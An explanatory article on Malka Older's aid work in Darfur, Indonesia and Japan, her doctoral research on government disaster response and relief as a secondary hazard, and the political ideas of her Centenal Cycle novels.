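# Malka Older: humanitarian worker, sociologist and novelist

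## Education and humanitarian work in Sudan, Indonesia and Japan

Malka Older is an American humanitarian worker, sociologist and novelist who has directed Global Voices, an international community of writers, translators and digital-rights activists, since September 2024. People who follow debates on data, democracy and technology mostly know Older for *Infomocracy* (2016), a novel in which one global body runs both the internet and elections. Older has also spoken on these subjects at events such as SXSW and the Personal Democracy Forum, according to Simon & Schuster's *Malka Older*.

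The aid work came before all of this. For posts without an exact date, the table gives the narrowest range the evidence allows.

| Date | Degree, post or publication |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Degree in literature, Harvard |
| About 2000 | Teaching in a small town in Japan |
| Year unknown | Master's in international relations and economics, Johns Hopkins |
| After December 2004 | Relief work in Sri Lanka following the Indian Ocean tsunami |
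| Between 2004 and early 2011 | Head of Mercy Corps' office in Darfur, Sudan |
| Around 2009 | Work in Indonesia, as Mercy Corps' director of programmes and as leader of a response team |
| March to at least June 2011 | Leader of Mercy Corps' tsunami relief in Japan |
| 2015 | Senior Fellow for Technology and Risk, Carnegie Council |
| Before mid-2016 | Emergency responses in Uganda and, as team leader, in Mali |
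| June 2016 | First novel, *Infomocracy* |
| Before 2019 | Disaster risk reduction specialist |
| 2019 | Doctorate, Sciences Po, Paris |
| Since September 2024 | Executive director of Global Voices, alongside a teaching post at Arizona State University |

### Education

Older, a member of the Harvard class of 1999 according to Harvard Magazine's *Malka Older's global sci-fi*, studied literature there. Older also has a master's in international relations and economics from Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies, according to Locus' *Malka Older* (2024). Twenty years after the first degree, Older earned a doctorate on how governments respond to disasters.

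Around 2000 Older also taught in a small Japanese town, where residents had to put out their rubbish in clear bags with their names on them, a rule meant to shame them into sorting their recycling. In Ledger's email interview *Malka Older*, she acknowledged that the rule was invasive but saw in it a shared responsibility for something that affected the whole town. Global Voices (2024) reports that Older speaks fluent Japanese and Spanish and conversational French, Italian and Indonesian. Two of her later postings were in Japan and Indonesia.

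### Mercy Corps and who decides what

Older's best-documented posts were with Mercy Corps, an international aid organisation that dates from 1979. According to Acted's *Mercy Corps*, the organisation brings emergency relief and then moves quickly to recovery, on the principle that "local markets are the best engines of sustainable recovery". That principle shaped much of Older's work in Indonesia and Japan. Mercy Corps' *Annual Report 2007* (2007) lists 23 market-development programmes, which supported 34,400 businesses, and a scheme that gave fortified soy milk to 240,000 schoolchildren in Indonesia.

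Mercy Corps, as the organisation was called when Older worked there, began a phased change of name to Prosper Global in September 2026. According to Devex's *Mercy Corps to become Prosper Global*, it had by then lost roughly two-thirds of its government funding and cut its staff by about 40 per cent.

Mercy Corps' recruitment notices give outsiders a better idea of aid work than job titles do, although none is for a post that Older held and duties vary from country to country. In the notice for Padang, in West Sumatra, the head of office is responsible for how the work runs there, which includes planning and evaluating programmes, managing the budget and staff, writing reports, and dealing with donors, local government and businesses. In *Area Manager*, a notice for western Sudan, the manager also represents the organisation in meetings with United Nations agencies and local authorities,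 within guidelines set by the director of programmes.

A director of programmes therefore works one level up, and has to combine the projects in different parts of a country into one strategy. According to another Mercy Corps notice, the country director coordinates the budget for the whole country and is responsible for financial controls and donor reports. A response team leader has a narrower and more hurried job, responding to a particular disaster by choosing which towns to work in, which local partner to work through and what to give people.

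### Sri Lanka, Uganda and Darfur

Older's earliest relief work with a known date was in Sri Lanka, after the tsunami of December 2004. The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, a separatist army, then controlled part of the island's north and east. Older told Young (2017), in *Political Misinformation, Statelessness, and Disaster Recovery*, about travelling through this territory and spending a night in the town of Mullaitivu. Government officials could not enter, and there was no grid electricity. The Tigers ran their own buses and radio stations and had decreed a different time zone, so aid workers there were in effect dealing with a separate state.

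Older also responded to an emergency in Uganda. The year is uncertain, but a Meerkat Press biographical note written before *Infomocracy* came out mentions both Uganda and Mali.

Older ran the Mercy Corps office in Darfur, a region of western Sudan where war drove very large numbers of people from their homes. Mercy Corps has worked in Sudan since 2004, according to its recruitment notice *Program Director*. Older told The Rumpus (2016) that she was there before South Sudan separated, which happened in July 2011. She was in Japan from March 2011, so she held the post sometime between 2004 and early 2011.

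Mercy Corps' *Sudan*, a dispatch about the border town of Um Dukhun, shows what such an office had to cope with. Staff there were putting up tents and giving out relief items to people who had fled from Sudan, Chad and the Central African Republic. Some were Sudanese who had taken refuge in Chad from the Darfur war and were now returning because of fighting in Chad. A head of office could hardly plan a camp like that for a fixed number of families.

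### Indonesia

As director of programmes in Indonesia, Older supervised a portfolio that the Carnegie Council's *Malka Older* calls large and diverse. It included work after the magnitude 7.6 earthquake that struck West Sumatra on 30 September 2009. In *Indonesia*, a dispatch written two and a half months after the earthquake, Older described returning to Padang after nearly two months away and finding that surprisingly little had changed. Electricity and water were working again, but wrecked buildings still lined the streets. In the countryside, where the damage was worst, many families were living in tents in their own yards.

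Mercy Corps used money from the British government's aid department to give more than 4,000 families vouchers for building materials, such as cement and roofing, which they could spend in local shops. It used private donations to pay for hazard mapping, so that the city government would know which areas were most exposed before it decided where and how to rebuild.

The mapping is an example of disaster risk reduction, which means work done before a disaster to reduce the harm it will do. Older also worked as a specialist in this field, advising on programmes worldwide, though it is unclear whether this came before or after the mapping. In Indonesia, the work involved helping people find escape routes to higher ground and practise using them. Mercy Corps reported that participants were well prepared when the Padang earthquake came. This claim deserves some caution because the organisation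 was judging its own programme and made no comparison with neighbourhoods that had no training.

Older told Ledger of usually having little regard for the United Nations in emergencies. On one response in Indonesia, however, the UN's coordinating office had sent an information management officer, who kept the maps, entered every organisation's data and shared the results with all of them as far as possible. Without a common map, two agencies can serve the same village while another gets nothing. The experience led Older to think of information management as a public good.

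### Japan, Mali and consulting

After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, Older led Mercy Corps' relief work in four coastal towns in northeastern Japan: Minamisanriku and Kesennuma in Miyagi prefecture, and Rikuzentakata and Ofunato in Iwate. Gutoff's *Progress report* gives their combined population as 148,000. GlobalPost (2016) and The World (2013) interviewed Older about the work in about May and June 2011; the years in parentheses are the dates of the web pages.

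Mercy Corps worked with a Japanese organisation, Peace Winds Japan, and gave out kerosene lamps, blankets, mattresses, tents and hygiene kits. Older began *Infomocracy* during this posting.

In an interview with GlobalPost, Older said she was most struck by how well Japan had prepared for everything except the nuclear accident. Phones received a warning perhaps 30 seconds before a tremor. Schools held frequent evacuation drills, and people knew that an earthquake could mean a tsunami, though some stayed put because they did not expect one so large. In Sri Lanka in 2004, people had run towards the shore to look at the bare seabed. At the time of the interview, about 15,000 people were confirmed dead in Japan and another 8,000 were missing, while 170,000 had died in the Indonesian province of Aceh in 2004 after an earthquake of comparable size. Older warned that disasters are tricky to compare,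 and Japan and Aceh did differ in wealth and building standards as well as in drills and warnings.

Older also led a response team in Mali. The consulting projects were in Ecuador, the Solomon Islands, Myanmar, Japan, Uganda and Sri Lanka, according to Global Voices. In The Qwillery (2016), Older described the life of a professional responder as "always on call, traveling constantly", a mixture of urgency and routine.

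### The Carnegie Council fellowship

In 2015 the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, an American body that holds and publishes discussions of moral questions in world politics, named Older its Senior Fellow for Technology and Risk. Older was then a doctoral candidate with long experience in aid work and had not yet published a novel, so the appointment recognised Older's humanitarian work and research rather than fiction. The fellowship's subject suited the Council's other work that year, which included taking a team of researchers in June to Fukushima, where the tsunami had set off the nuclear accident.

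Older's connection with the Carnegie Council continued after the fellowship. On 11 October 2018, in the week of Hurricane Michael, the Council released a podcast episode on the ethics of disaster response (*Global Ethics Weekly*, 2018), in which Older drew on Sri Lanka, Darfur and Fukushima. The episode discussed why "rich" countries are sometimes less prepared for earthquakes and hurricanes than poorer ones. Older had encountered an example in May 2011, when a 5.2-magnitude earthquake brought down many old buildings in Spain while Japan was having aftershocks of that size every day. The comparison is a little unfair to Spain, because damage also depends on an earthquake's depth and distance, but it shows that a country that can afford safe buildings may not have them.

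This reflects Older's view, expressed in several interviews, that disasters are not natural even when the hazards that cause them are. Whether a house falls depends on how a society funds and regulates construction. Older told The Qwillery that the help survivors find likewise depends on what kinds of organisations exist, who funds them, what they consider appropriate and how they decide who gets help.

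### Goods, vouchers and the right to choose

Older's daily work in Japan involved decisions such as what an aid organisation should give a family that has lost everything and is moving into a prefabricated house.

In the first days after a disaster, goods are the right form of aid because everyone needs basics such as blankets, and choice doesn't matter. A standard package can still make sense some weeks later. The Japanese Red Cross gave each household in temporary housing the same six appliances, including a refrigerator, a rice cooker and a flat-screen television. Older conceded that this looked like a lot, but people were going to live there for at least two years. Beyond such basics, needs differ. One family lacks school clothes and another lacks pans, so an organisation that buys for both will sometimes guess wrong.

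Mercy Corps gave survivors vouchers worth $124 as they moved in. They could buy what they were missing at a shop, and Older thought that choosing for themselves brought back a little normality. The money also went to local shopkeepers, who needed customers. Tying the vouchers to the move made the scheme simple to run, but a rule like that misses anyone who lost as much and went to live with relatives, unless another scheme covers them.

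Vouchers were of no use in Minamisanriku and Rikuzentakata, where no shops had survived. Mercy Corps supplied local traders with mobile shops instead of going back to handing out goods, which would have been easier. The traders took the mobile shops, which Older compared to a hot dog cart that sold tofu, round the evacuation centres and housing sites. The worry was that trade would otherwise move to other towns for good. The approach has short-term drawbacks, since a cart carries less than a lorry and somebody has to choose which traders get one, and it is worthwhile only if the town's economy restarts.

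In Padang the vouchers gave people much less choice, since they could be spent only on building materials. The risk was that people would use the materials to build unsafe houses. One woman told Older she planned to replace her wooden house with a cement one, which Mercy Corps was helping to pay for. A heavy, badly built house can be deadlier in an earthquake than a light wooden one. Older told her to build it safely and pointed her to a desk of leaflets. Mercy Corps had also paid a specialist organisation, Build Change, to provide training in sound construction, but the woman was free to ignore both the advice and the training. Paying only for houses that had passed an inspection would have been safer but slow, with more than 4,000 families involved, many of them in tents.

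The evidence that the vouchers worked is thin. A shopkeeper near Padang told Older that many more people were buying that week, but an increase would be expected while an aid organisation was handing out vouchers. Mercy Corps already favoured local markets before either disaster, and neither of Older's accounts includes figures for how many houses were built safely or how many shops stayed open. The argument that vouchers let people choose what to buy is stronger because it does not depend on the economic effects. Adults who have lost their homes still know better than a visitor what they need.

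Older was less sure how far to apply the same principle to running the relief effort itself. Japan let in few international organisations. Older could think of only three besides Mercy Corps, and the United Nations was not in charge as it had been in Haiti. Local officials and people such as school principals took the lead. They spoke the language, had their neighbours' trust and fitted into the town's existing order. Many of them were also severely traumatised, knew little of international relief standards and had few sources of help when they burned out. Older could take leave at home in Boston, where the interview took place, but a principal in Rikuzentakata lived in the disaster area.

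## Research on how governments reorganise after disasters

The Japanese officials who ran relief efforts in their own ruined towns gave Older a research subject. In The World's *A decade after Katrina, one researcher looks for global lessons* (2015), Older recalled that local people had lost so much that they struggled to work out what they needed or how outsiders could help. New Orleans had similar trouble after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Older said most countries agree that local people should lead, but that this is very hard to do "when the non-locals come in and have more money and more expertise". Human failures made both disasters worse. Faulty levees left much of New Orleans under water, and Japan had the meltdown at Fukushima.

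### The thesis

Older compared the two disasters in *Organizing after disaster* (2019), her doctoral thesis at Sciences Po, a social sciences university in Paris. The thesis belongs to the sociology of organizations, which studies how organisations work in practice, including how they depart from their formal plans. Older asked how local governments, and the tier between them and the national government, reorganise after a disaster has overwhelmed them, and what this shows about the role of the state.

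Older studied very large disasters. Katrina killed about 1,800 people, according to Castor and Bartesaghi (2016), and the 2011 tsunami killed about 19,000, according to *After the Deluge* (2025). She worked from documents and original interviews. The interviews quoted in her other work include one in 2013 with Oliver Thomas, who was president of the New Orleans City Council during Katrina, and two in 2014 with officials of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). By then, the interviewees had had about eight years of public argument to settle on a version of events, so their memories are better evidence of how they justified their decisions than of how they made them.

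The thesis record lists six other scholars, presumably as supervisors and examiners. Olivier Borraz, listed first, is a sociologist who joined the CNRS, France's national research organisation, in 1995, according to Borraz's CV (2026). Diane Vaughan is an American sociologist known for a study of how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger despite a fault that its engineers had come to accept. Arjen Boin is a Dutch political scientist who studies crisis management. The others are Sandrine Revet, François Dedieu and Patrick Le Galès.

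Older starts from the premise that a disaster overwhelms plans and breaks up the government bodies that have to carry them out. This happened in Minamisanriku, one of the towns where she had worked. Japan's weather agency issued a high-level tsunami warning three minutes after the earthquake. The water in the town reached 19.6 metres, according to Miyagi Prefecture. It swept through the crisis management centre, from which the town had planned to coordinate its response, and killed Miki Endo, an emergency worker who had been calling out warnings to residents.

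If a centre survives, the response may still go on without it. Some centres permanently lose control of part of the work, but Older found that most reorganise to become relevant again. In doing so, they express, and to some extent create, the state's idealised image of itself in a crisis. A room with wall maps, regular briefings and a chain of command makes the government look in charge, even if the crews outside have been making their own decisions for days.

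Operational teams gradually build more elaborate structures, and their improvised procedures become routines. They then face decisions for which they have no formal basis, and rely on their own ideas of what the state is for. In *Disaster Response as Secondary Hazard*, Older (2019) lists some of the questions that governments leave open: whether they should replace lost property, help the people who lost most, help the most vulnerable or rebuild in a better way. An official with ten trailers for thirty families has to answer these questions, and two officials could rank the same families differently without either breaking a rule.

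FEMA went through a similar change on a larger scale. Its formal job is to coordinate other agencies and manage grants, and after Katrina it insisted that it had never been a first responder. But the public expected more, and over time the agency became more involved. One long-serving official described this to Older as "mission creep to a certain degree". FEMA was building capacity to make up for weak local governments while urging those governments to look after themselves.

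Older found that the official evaluations at the end of a disaster response were also improvised. They project professionalism and stability, but the processes behind them differed. After Katrina, the White House, the Senate and the House of Representatives each produced a report, with no common method or agreed benchmarks. The reports were critical, and the House called its own *A Failure of Initiative*. Holding a formal inquiry is still reassuring, because it implies that somebody knows what a proper response would have looked like.

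At all these levels Older saw a struggle to rebuild normal life. Disasters reaffirm government by reminding people why stability is worth having, but they also threaten government's existence. Older concludes that governments therefore do not treat disaster response as a field of public policy. This inference needs some explanation. In education or health, a government sets targets, compares results and argues every year about who should get what. A disaster looks like an interruption, and a government that mainly wants it to end has little reason to debate beforehand what a good response would be.

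American history fits this account, because the federal role in disasters grew one law at a time without anyone settling its limits. Until 1950, Congress had to pass a special law each time it wanted to help repair public facilities after a disaster, and the federal government had no formal system for helping individual citizens until 1969.

Older returned to the same interviews and documents in *Temporary Organizations in Disaster Response*, an article published online in December 2022 and in print two years later. Most modern governments respond to a disaster by setting up explicitly temporary bodies. Each has a specific task and is expected to dissolve and hand authority back to the permanent organisation once the task is done, though nobody knows in advance when that will be. Older's main finding is that this arrangement lets a government present the crisis as external, caused by uncontrollable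 natural forces, and ignore its links to long-term policy on housing, health and education.

A government may close a relief office simply because the work has run out, so a temporary body doesn't prove that the government wants to avoid blame. Still, the effect could be the same whatever the motive. If a neighbourhood flooded because its housing was bad, an office that closes in two years is poorly suited to dealing with the housing. Jarzabkowski, Meissner and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view from a different theory in *What's 'Natural' About Disasters?*. They argue that calling disasters natural places them beyond human action and so makes them more common, and that the drive to resume everyday life often takes precedence.

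### Relief as a secondary hazard

Disaster survivors sometimes describe the relief effort as a second disaster. The influx of aid organisations after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 became known as "the second tsunami". Thomas told Older that the recovery, the neglect and the politics in New Orleans were all worse than Katrina. Older bases a theory on such complaints. She treats disaster response as a secondary hazard, a further event that happens to people after the earthquake or flood and can itself harm them.

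The theory draws on earlier sociological research, which found that natural disasters tend to unite a community, at least at first, whereas technological disasters tend to divide it. Steve Kroll-Smith and Stephen Couch studied Centralia, a Pennsylvania town with a long-burning underground fire, where residents split into groups that competed for control of the crisis. In a 1997 review of such studies, William Freudenburg attributed the difference to uncertainty about the harm, quarrels over blame and loss of trust in institutions. Older claims that relief can produce all three, even after a natural disaster.

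People who don't know whether their water is contaminated can suffer more psychologically than people who can see what they have lost. Aid also creates uncertainty, because budgets take weeks or months to settle and survivors cannot tell what they will get or when. Japan's government first offered temporary housing for two years, then extended the term because permanent homes were late. Families also had to guess what their neighbours would do, because the government was likely to spend less on rebuilding a town if few people returned. An academic in Kobe told Older that even members of one household could disagree, with the father wanting to go back and his wife and children wanting to leave.

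Blame does more direct damage. After Katrina, politicians and academics blamed residents for not evacuating, although the authorities had urged them to trust the levees that then broke. In Mississippi, the first housing money went to insured homeowners, which often left out the people who needed it most. Widening the scheme took years and civil rights lawsuits. Generosity can also cause resentment. In Aceh, several agencies built houses of different shapes and types in the same village, and a resident told researchers that this made people jealous.

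People expect the government to protect them and to make up for it when it fails. When it does neither, they are slower to trust it next time. Being ignored probably also reduces trust. Older cites a survey by ALNAP, a network of humanitarian organisations, in three disaster areas. Of the people who had received aid, 33 per cent said that agencies had consulted them beforehand. Only 19 per cent of those, or about 6 per cent of all the recipients surveyed, said that the agency had changed anything as a result.

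Older traces these problems to different weaknesses in international and domestic relief. International organisations have worked hard on standards, notably through the Sphere Project, which a group of them set up in 1997. But survivors cannot vote them out, and many of these organisations leave within months. Governments face elections, but FEMA's standards cover matters such as radio systems and the wording of requests, not how much water each person should get per day. Voters who want to punish a bad response therefore have no agreed way to measure how bad it was. Older proposes treating disasters like any other public policy issue, with standards, comparisons and, ideally, transparency.

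Older's examples come from many disasters and illustrate well how relief could divide people. They are less persuasive as proof that it does, because the chapter does not compare similar communities that received more and less outside help. The worst disasters attract the most aid and also put the most strain on neighbours, so the effects of the aid are hard to separate from those of the disaster. Older acknowledges that a relief effort is not equivalent to a chemical leak and that most responses help at least some people.

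Older attributes much of the damage to unclear goals, yet the insurance rule in Mississippi was clear enough, and people resented it because they thought it unfair. The remedy of publishing standards would tell survivors what to expect, but choosing those standards would still be a political decision. In *Research on Politics of Disaster Risk Governance*, Hilhorst, Boersma and Raju (2020) similarly argue that disaster governance looks technical but is deeply political.

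### Too much money after the 2004 tsunami

Older's chapter *When Is Too Much Money Worse Than Too Little?* (2015) is about the response to the 2004 tsunami, for which donors gave arguably more than the work required. The response was unprecedented both in its size and in the large share that came from outside the usual institutions. Older found that the extra money did not improve performance. It raised unrealistic expectations and led organisations to favour projects that would look good in the media over those that people needed.

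Surprisingly, the organisations kept competing, some still for grants and others now for people to help, who had become scarcer than money. Older found that competition tended to make performance worse. In an ordinary market, competing for customers should improve the service, but the survivors were not paying, so an organisation could please its donors without pleasing the survivors. She returned to the subject in a French chapter on competing amid abundance, in Castel, Hénaut and Marchal's *Faire la concurrence* (2016).

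In January 2005, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Charities Debate When to Say They Have Enough*, one charity was already asking that future gifts be available for other emergencies, and others said they would stop collecting once they had enough. The president of the US fund for UNICEF feared that people would wrongly conclude that nobody needed more. The first charity to say it has enough and stop fundraising loses donations to its rivals.

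Competition may be only part of the reason for poor work. In Stanford APARC's *Economists suggest how to better allocate donations for disaster relief*, the economist Yong Suk Lee points out that huge demand for reconstruction brings less-skilled workers into the market, which lowers average quality. That could happen even if every organisation cooperated. Lee advises aid organisations to oversee projects as well as pay for them, which takes staff and time that a bigger budget does not immediately provide.

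### What two cases can show

Hurricane Katrina and the 2011 tsunami in Japan both struck rich countries with working governments, so poverty cannot explain the collapse that Older's thesis describes. Katrina became a byword for government failure, while Japan's response disappointed many people but did not gain that reputation. If officials improvised in both cases, improvisation is not limited to unusually bad responses.

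Two catastrophes are too few to show how often this happens, though. Plans may hold up well in smaller floods and earthquakes, and studying places where they broke down leaves out those successes. The results also do not carry over easily to a country where foreign organisations take over much of the work, as Older's own contrast between domestic and international relief implies.

Other disaster researchers would dispute the word "collapse". SSRC's *Improvising Disaster in the City of Jazz*, an essay on New Orleans, argues that a disaster may cripple a social system but does not completely destroy it. The disagreement is partly about scale, since a town hall can disappear while the wider society keeps working. Older's thesis also covers organisations that re-emerge.

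Improvisation also has defenders. According to *Improvisation, Creativity, and the Art of Emergency Management*, emergency managers have tended to see it as a sign that someone failed to plan, and even scholars who value it have ranked it below planning. Yet planners write detailed plans to avoid improvising while knowing that they will have to improvise. On this view, a team that makes up a procedure in a wrecked town may be doing its job well. This doesn't address Older's more specific worry, which is about improvising rules for who deserves a house rather than improvising supply routes.

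Older acknowledges that a decade in humanitarian work has biased her towards seeing international relief as normal and government emergency management as deviant. She accepts that managing chaos is a legitimate aim for a government, but says the lack of clarity about it troubles her.

### University posts and predictive fictions

Older did her doctoral research at the Centre de Sociologie des Organisations at Sciences Po, and has also been affiliated with the university's Crisis Lab. She is a faculty associate at Arizona State University, where her profile lists courses from autumn 2021 to spring 2025. It also lists academic work on the pandemic, democracy and climate scenarios, and a chapter on *Infomocracy* as a simulation.

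Older teaches humanitarian aid and what she calls predictive fictions. She argues in a short essay, *Predictive Fictions and Speculative Futures*, in the Nordic journal Fafnir (2022), that forecasts and scenarios are kinds of stories about the future. Her first example is the weather forecast. People joke that it is wrong, yet it appears with the news, and presenters say that tomorrow will be sunny. Drawing on the sociologist Gary Alan Fine, Older points out that forecasters treat inexact measurements from one spot as precise data for a whole city. She also counts economic forecasts, election polls and cost–benefit analyses as fictions, based on varying amounts of science.

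Older thinks that such predictions seem factual because they use numbers and, even more, because they leave out individuals. Her best example comes from *Mission Improbable*, in which the sociologist Lee Clarke studied the contingency plans of dangerous industries such as oil shipping and nuclear power, and called them fantasy documents. People appear in these plans as categories that do what is required, such as bus drivers who will go into a fallout zone to evacuate residents. The plans leave out the fact that bus drivers have their own children to collect. The thesis also describes plans of this kind, which fail on the first day.

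Older thinks good science fiction can do better, because it imagines particular people behaving oddly and does not pretend to be certain. She admits that much of it is not good. Disaster films are full of mass panic, which contradicts both the research and what she saw in the field, and she wants readers to examine a story's rigour as they would a scientific paper's methods. When someone asked about the future of aid work, she answered with a story about an earthquake in Mexico in 2051, according to Other Futures, a Dutch festival where she spoke in 2021.

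Calling a weather forecast fiction goes too far. A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain is admitting uncertainty, and unlike a novel, such forecasts can be checked over a year by seeing whether it rained on about 70 per cent of those days. The argument applies much better to a contingency plan for a nuclear accident, which may go untested for forty years.

Older ends the essay by defending uncertainty, which may be frightening but leaves people free to shape what happens. In the work on secondary hazards, uncertainty wears communities down. I think both can be true, depending on who gets to decide. A family in temporary housing in Japan did not know whether its town would be rebuilt, and other people would make most of the decisions that determined it.

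## Novels and stories since Infomocracy

Older's first published science fiction story, "Tear Tracks", appeared on Tor.com in October 2015, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Older, Malka*. *Infomocracy* followed in June 2016. Older had begun the novel in Japan during the tsunami response, and its opening scene draws on a run-down parlour she kept passing on drives to and from disaster sites. The parlour was called "21st Century" and offered pachinko, a Japanese gambling game a little like pinball. In the novel it has closed, and a campaign worker called Ken slips inside to meet an informant, who is pointing a spear gun at him.

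Older told Peper (2017), in *Malka Older's 'Infomocracy' Imagines a New Path for Democracy*, that *Infomocracy* grew out of her frustration with separatist conflicts in countries where she had lived and worked, and with the 2012 United States presidential election. During the election, she found it harder and harder to argue about policy with friends because they no longer agreed on basic facts. To address the first problem, she replaced nation-states with very small political units. To address the second, she invented a global body that supplies everyone with checked information. Both ideas run through the Centenal Cycle, the trilogy that continues with *Null States* (2017) and *State Tectonics* (2018).

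### How micro-democracy works

The trilogy begins in about the 2060s, twenty years after most nation-states gave way to a system called micro-democracy. Its basic unit is the centenal, an area of about 100,000 people that can be a few blocks of Dhaka or hundreds of miles of tundra. Each centenal elects a government, and the same government can run in centenals all over the world. In *Infomocracy*, there are 2,207 registered governments (Older, 2016). There are nearly 100,000 centenals, so almost ten billion people must live under the system.

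Some of the governments are companies, such as PhilipMorris. Others represent a nation, a religion or a programme. Ken works for Policy1st, which campaigns only on its policies and refuses to put forward a leader. This annoys nearly every voter he meets.

Laws can change from one street to the next. Walking to work in Jakarta, Ken buys fruit from a cart in a UNICEF-run centenal and must finish it before crossing into the next, where eating in the street is illegal. Later a car chases him into a pedestrian-only centenal, and the anti-vehicle defences in the road blow out its tyres.

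The government with the most centenals worldwide holds what the novels call the Supermajority. The name is misleading because the winner needs only more centenals than any rival, not a majority. The invented election below shows a possible result. It has five centenals of 60,000 voters, each in a different city, and assumes that whoever gets the most votes in a centenal wins it. Harbour and Orchard are global governments, and each city also has its own local government.

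| Centenal | Harbour | Orchard | Local government | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagos | 24,000 | 21,000 | 15,000 | Harbour |
| Lima | 24,000 | 21,000 | 15,000 | Harbour |
| Osaka | 6,000 | 48,000 | 6,000 | Orchard |
| Oslo | 6,000 | 20,000 | 34,000 | Oslo's own |
| Perth | 6,000 | 20,000 | 34,000 | Perth's own |
| **All five** | **66,000** | **130,000** | **104,000** | **Harbour, with two centenals** |

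Harbour takes the Supermajority with 22 per cent of the votes, although Orchard has 43 per cent, because Orchard won more votes in Osaka than it needed. If 1,501 people in Lagos had switched from Harbour to Orchard, Orchard would have won two centenals to Harbour's one and taken the Supermajority. This is why the novel's campaigners work so hard to win individual centenals. Policy1st needs about 500 more to be in contention, and Ken works out that one in six of its 3,000 campaign staff would have to win one.

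Most people in Oslo and Perth still get the local government they voted for, whoever holds the Supermajority. How much they have lost depends on the Supermajority's powers, which readers disagree about. Mal Warwick on Books, a review site, treats the Supermajority as a world government in a highly federal system. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *A Political History of the Future*, a review of *State Tectonics*, calls the Supermajority's powers very vague and notes that by the third book some of the system's founders regret this. They had never meant the Supermajority to be a world government, but people came to see it as one.

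### Information and the end of privacy

An organisation called Information runs the elections, the internet and most of the surveillance. Older described it to The Rumpus as "the UN plus Google". It began with money from lawsuits, the first of which Americans brought after discovering that diet soda was not helping them lose weight.

Its staff annotate advertisements, speeches and even shop goods, and the notes appear in front of people's eyes. Before an election they also publish comparison sheets that give each government's stated position on each issue, what it would mean in practice and how far the government's record departs from it. A voter can call up a personal version that estimates the tax bill, the school budget and the chance that the local bar will close. Debates are audio-only. Older told The Rumpus that voters give far too much weight to looks, and pointed out how tall American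 presidents tend to be.

Older said that in theory Information never censors and only adds, but its staff go further in practice. In *Infomocracy*, when someone sets up giant burning letters over Buenos Aires that call a politician a dictator, one team projects a rebuttal and another tries to clean up the recordings. Lawyers, Guns & Money describes staff removing false statements to stop them from spreading. Older accepts that no such body could be impartial, since somebody has to choose what to show.

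People lose privacy as a result, because cameras record almost everything they do in public and anyone can search the recordings. People can hide some personal details but can hardly lie about them. Policy1st wants Ken to pose as a graduate student, so it has to enrol him in a real, if cheap, PhD programme.

### Narrative disorder

Mishima, a security agent for Information in the trilogy, has been diagnosed with narrative disorder. Older told Harvard Magazine that the condition is partly "an addiction to narrative content, to wanting to distract ourselves with stories". She said it also changes how people expect events to unfold and others to behave, and that because they act on those expectations, "we end up changing reality".

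Mishima misreads her lover as a spy and stabs him in the leg, but she also spots a veiled threat of war before her colleagues do. Other people are trying to live out stories too, usually without noticing, so someone who sees stories everywhere will sometimes guess their next move. The diagnosis makes it harder for her to be taken seriously, because her superiors can blame any hunch on her illness.

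Older had been thinking about the symptoms since college, and gives Don Quixote as the classic case. She says she has the disorder herself and that nearly everyone does to some degree. She thinks living in different societies helps, because each has its own idea of what makes a good story. She also avoids planning her plots so that she doesn't fall back on genre conventions.

### The case for letting people leave

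In October 2017, days after Catalonia's independence referendum, Older made her fiction's political argument in nonfiction. WGBH's *Why I'm pro-secession for anyone who wants it* (2017), which she wrote for The World, gives her gut answer to who should have a nation-state: "Whoever wants one!" Her experience in Sri Lanka, Sudan and Indonesia had led her to think that fighting to hold a country together often took more lives and money than letting part of it go. Nearly every other country she knew also had a separatist movement, if a quieter one. She concluded that the nation-state itself was at fault, because it always leaves some group feeling that it does not belong.

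Older admits that secession alone does not solve this. Splitting one nationalist state into two leaves new minorities in both, and a mixed city cannot be divided cleanly. Micro-democracy is meant to deal with the problem by separating government from territory. In *On Infomocracy and Voting on Where You Want to Belong* (Reactor, 2017; first published in 2016), she argues that people could get the taxes and services they prefer without moving, and that governments would have to compete for them. Some countries already have scattered territory, such as the United States with Alaska and France with Réunion. The main difficulty is getting countries to give up land, which she says makes the idea science fiction rather than a policy proposal.

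The argument is strongest where a minority lives together and wants something its national government refuses. It is weaker when Older compares the harm of civil war with the harm of separation, because a separation can itself start a war over borders, oil or the people left on the wrong side. She recognises part of this difficulty in the essay, where she writes that whoever decides which 100,000 people belong together will largely decide which government they choose, which is gerrymandering again on a smaller scale.

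### What goes wrong

Even in a unit of 100,000 people, many voters don't get the government they want. In the invented election above, 60 per cent of the voters in Lagos wanted somebody other than Harbour. People in *Infomocracy* who disagree with their neighbours often move, and the system loosens its border controls after an election to let them. Governments gather supporters into their own centenals and spread into neighbouring ones, a process that a journalist in the novel calls "mandergerrying". Occasionally this sorts people by race as well as by opinion. Older's essay recommends micro-democracy because fewer people would need to migrate, but in the novel it encourages migration.

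Distance causes a different problem. PhilipMorris is popular in Jakarta, where it subsidises cigarettes, jobs and sometimes cars. It funds these subsidies through the long hours and low wages of its workers in Papua and Maluku, at the other end of Indonesia. Anyone can look this up, but few people do. One of Ken's colleagues says that "you can give a voter Information, but you can't make him think".

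Liberty, a large corporate government, is quietly telling voters in Okinawa that it will annex the rest of Japan if it wins the Supermajority. Older has an informant in a pachinko parlour add that Liberty's people always say "annex peacefully". The message is vague enough to get past the fact-checkers, who compare statements with records and are poorly equipped to handle hints.

Domaine, the book's fiercest critic of the system, objects that nobody ever voted for it. He takes this complaint to a Saudi sheikh, hoping for money. Saudi Arabia is one of the null states, which have stayed outside micro-democracy. The sheikh refuses with good reason, since nothing suits him better than a world that believes in its elections while governments "do exactly as they please".

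*Null States* moves to what used to be Sudan, where Older had run an aid office. An assassin kills the head of a local government that has been calling on oppressed ethnic groups to unite. Information's staff expected national feeling to fade once nations had gone, but it hasn't. Land also matters more than they assumed, because people in a poor, dry region still fight over who controls it.

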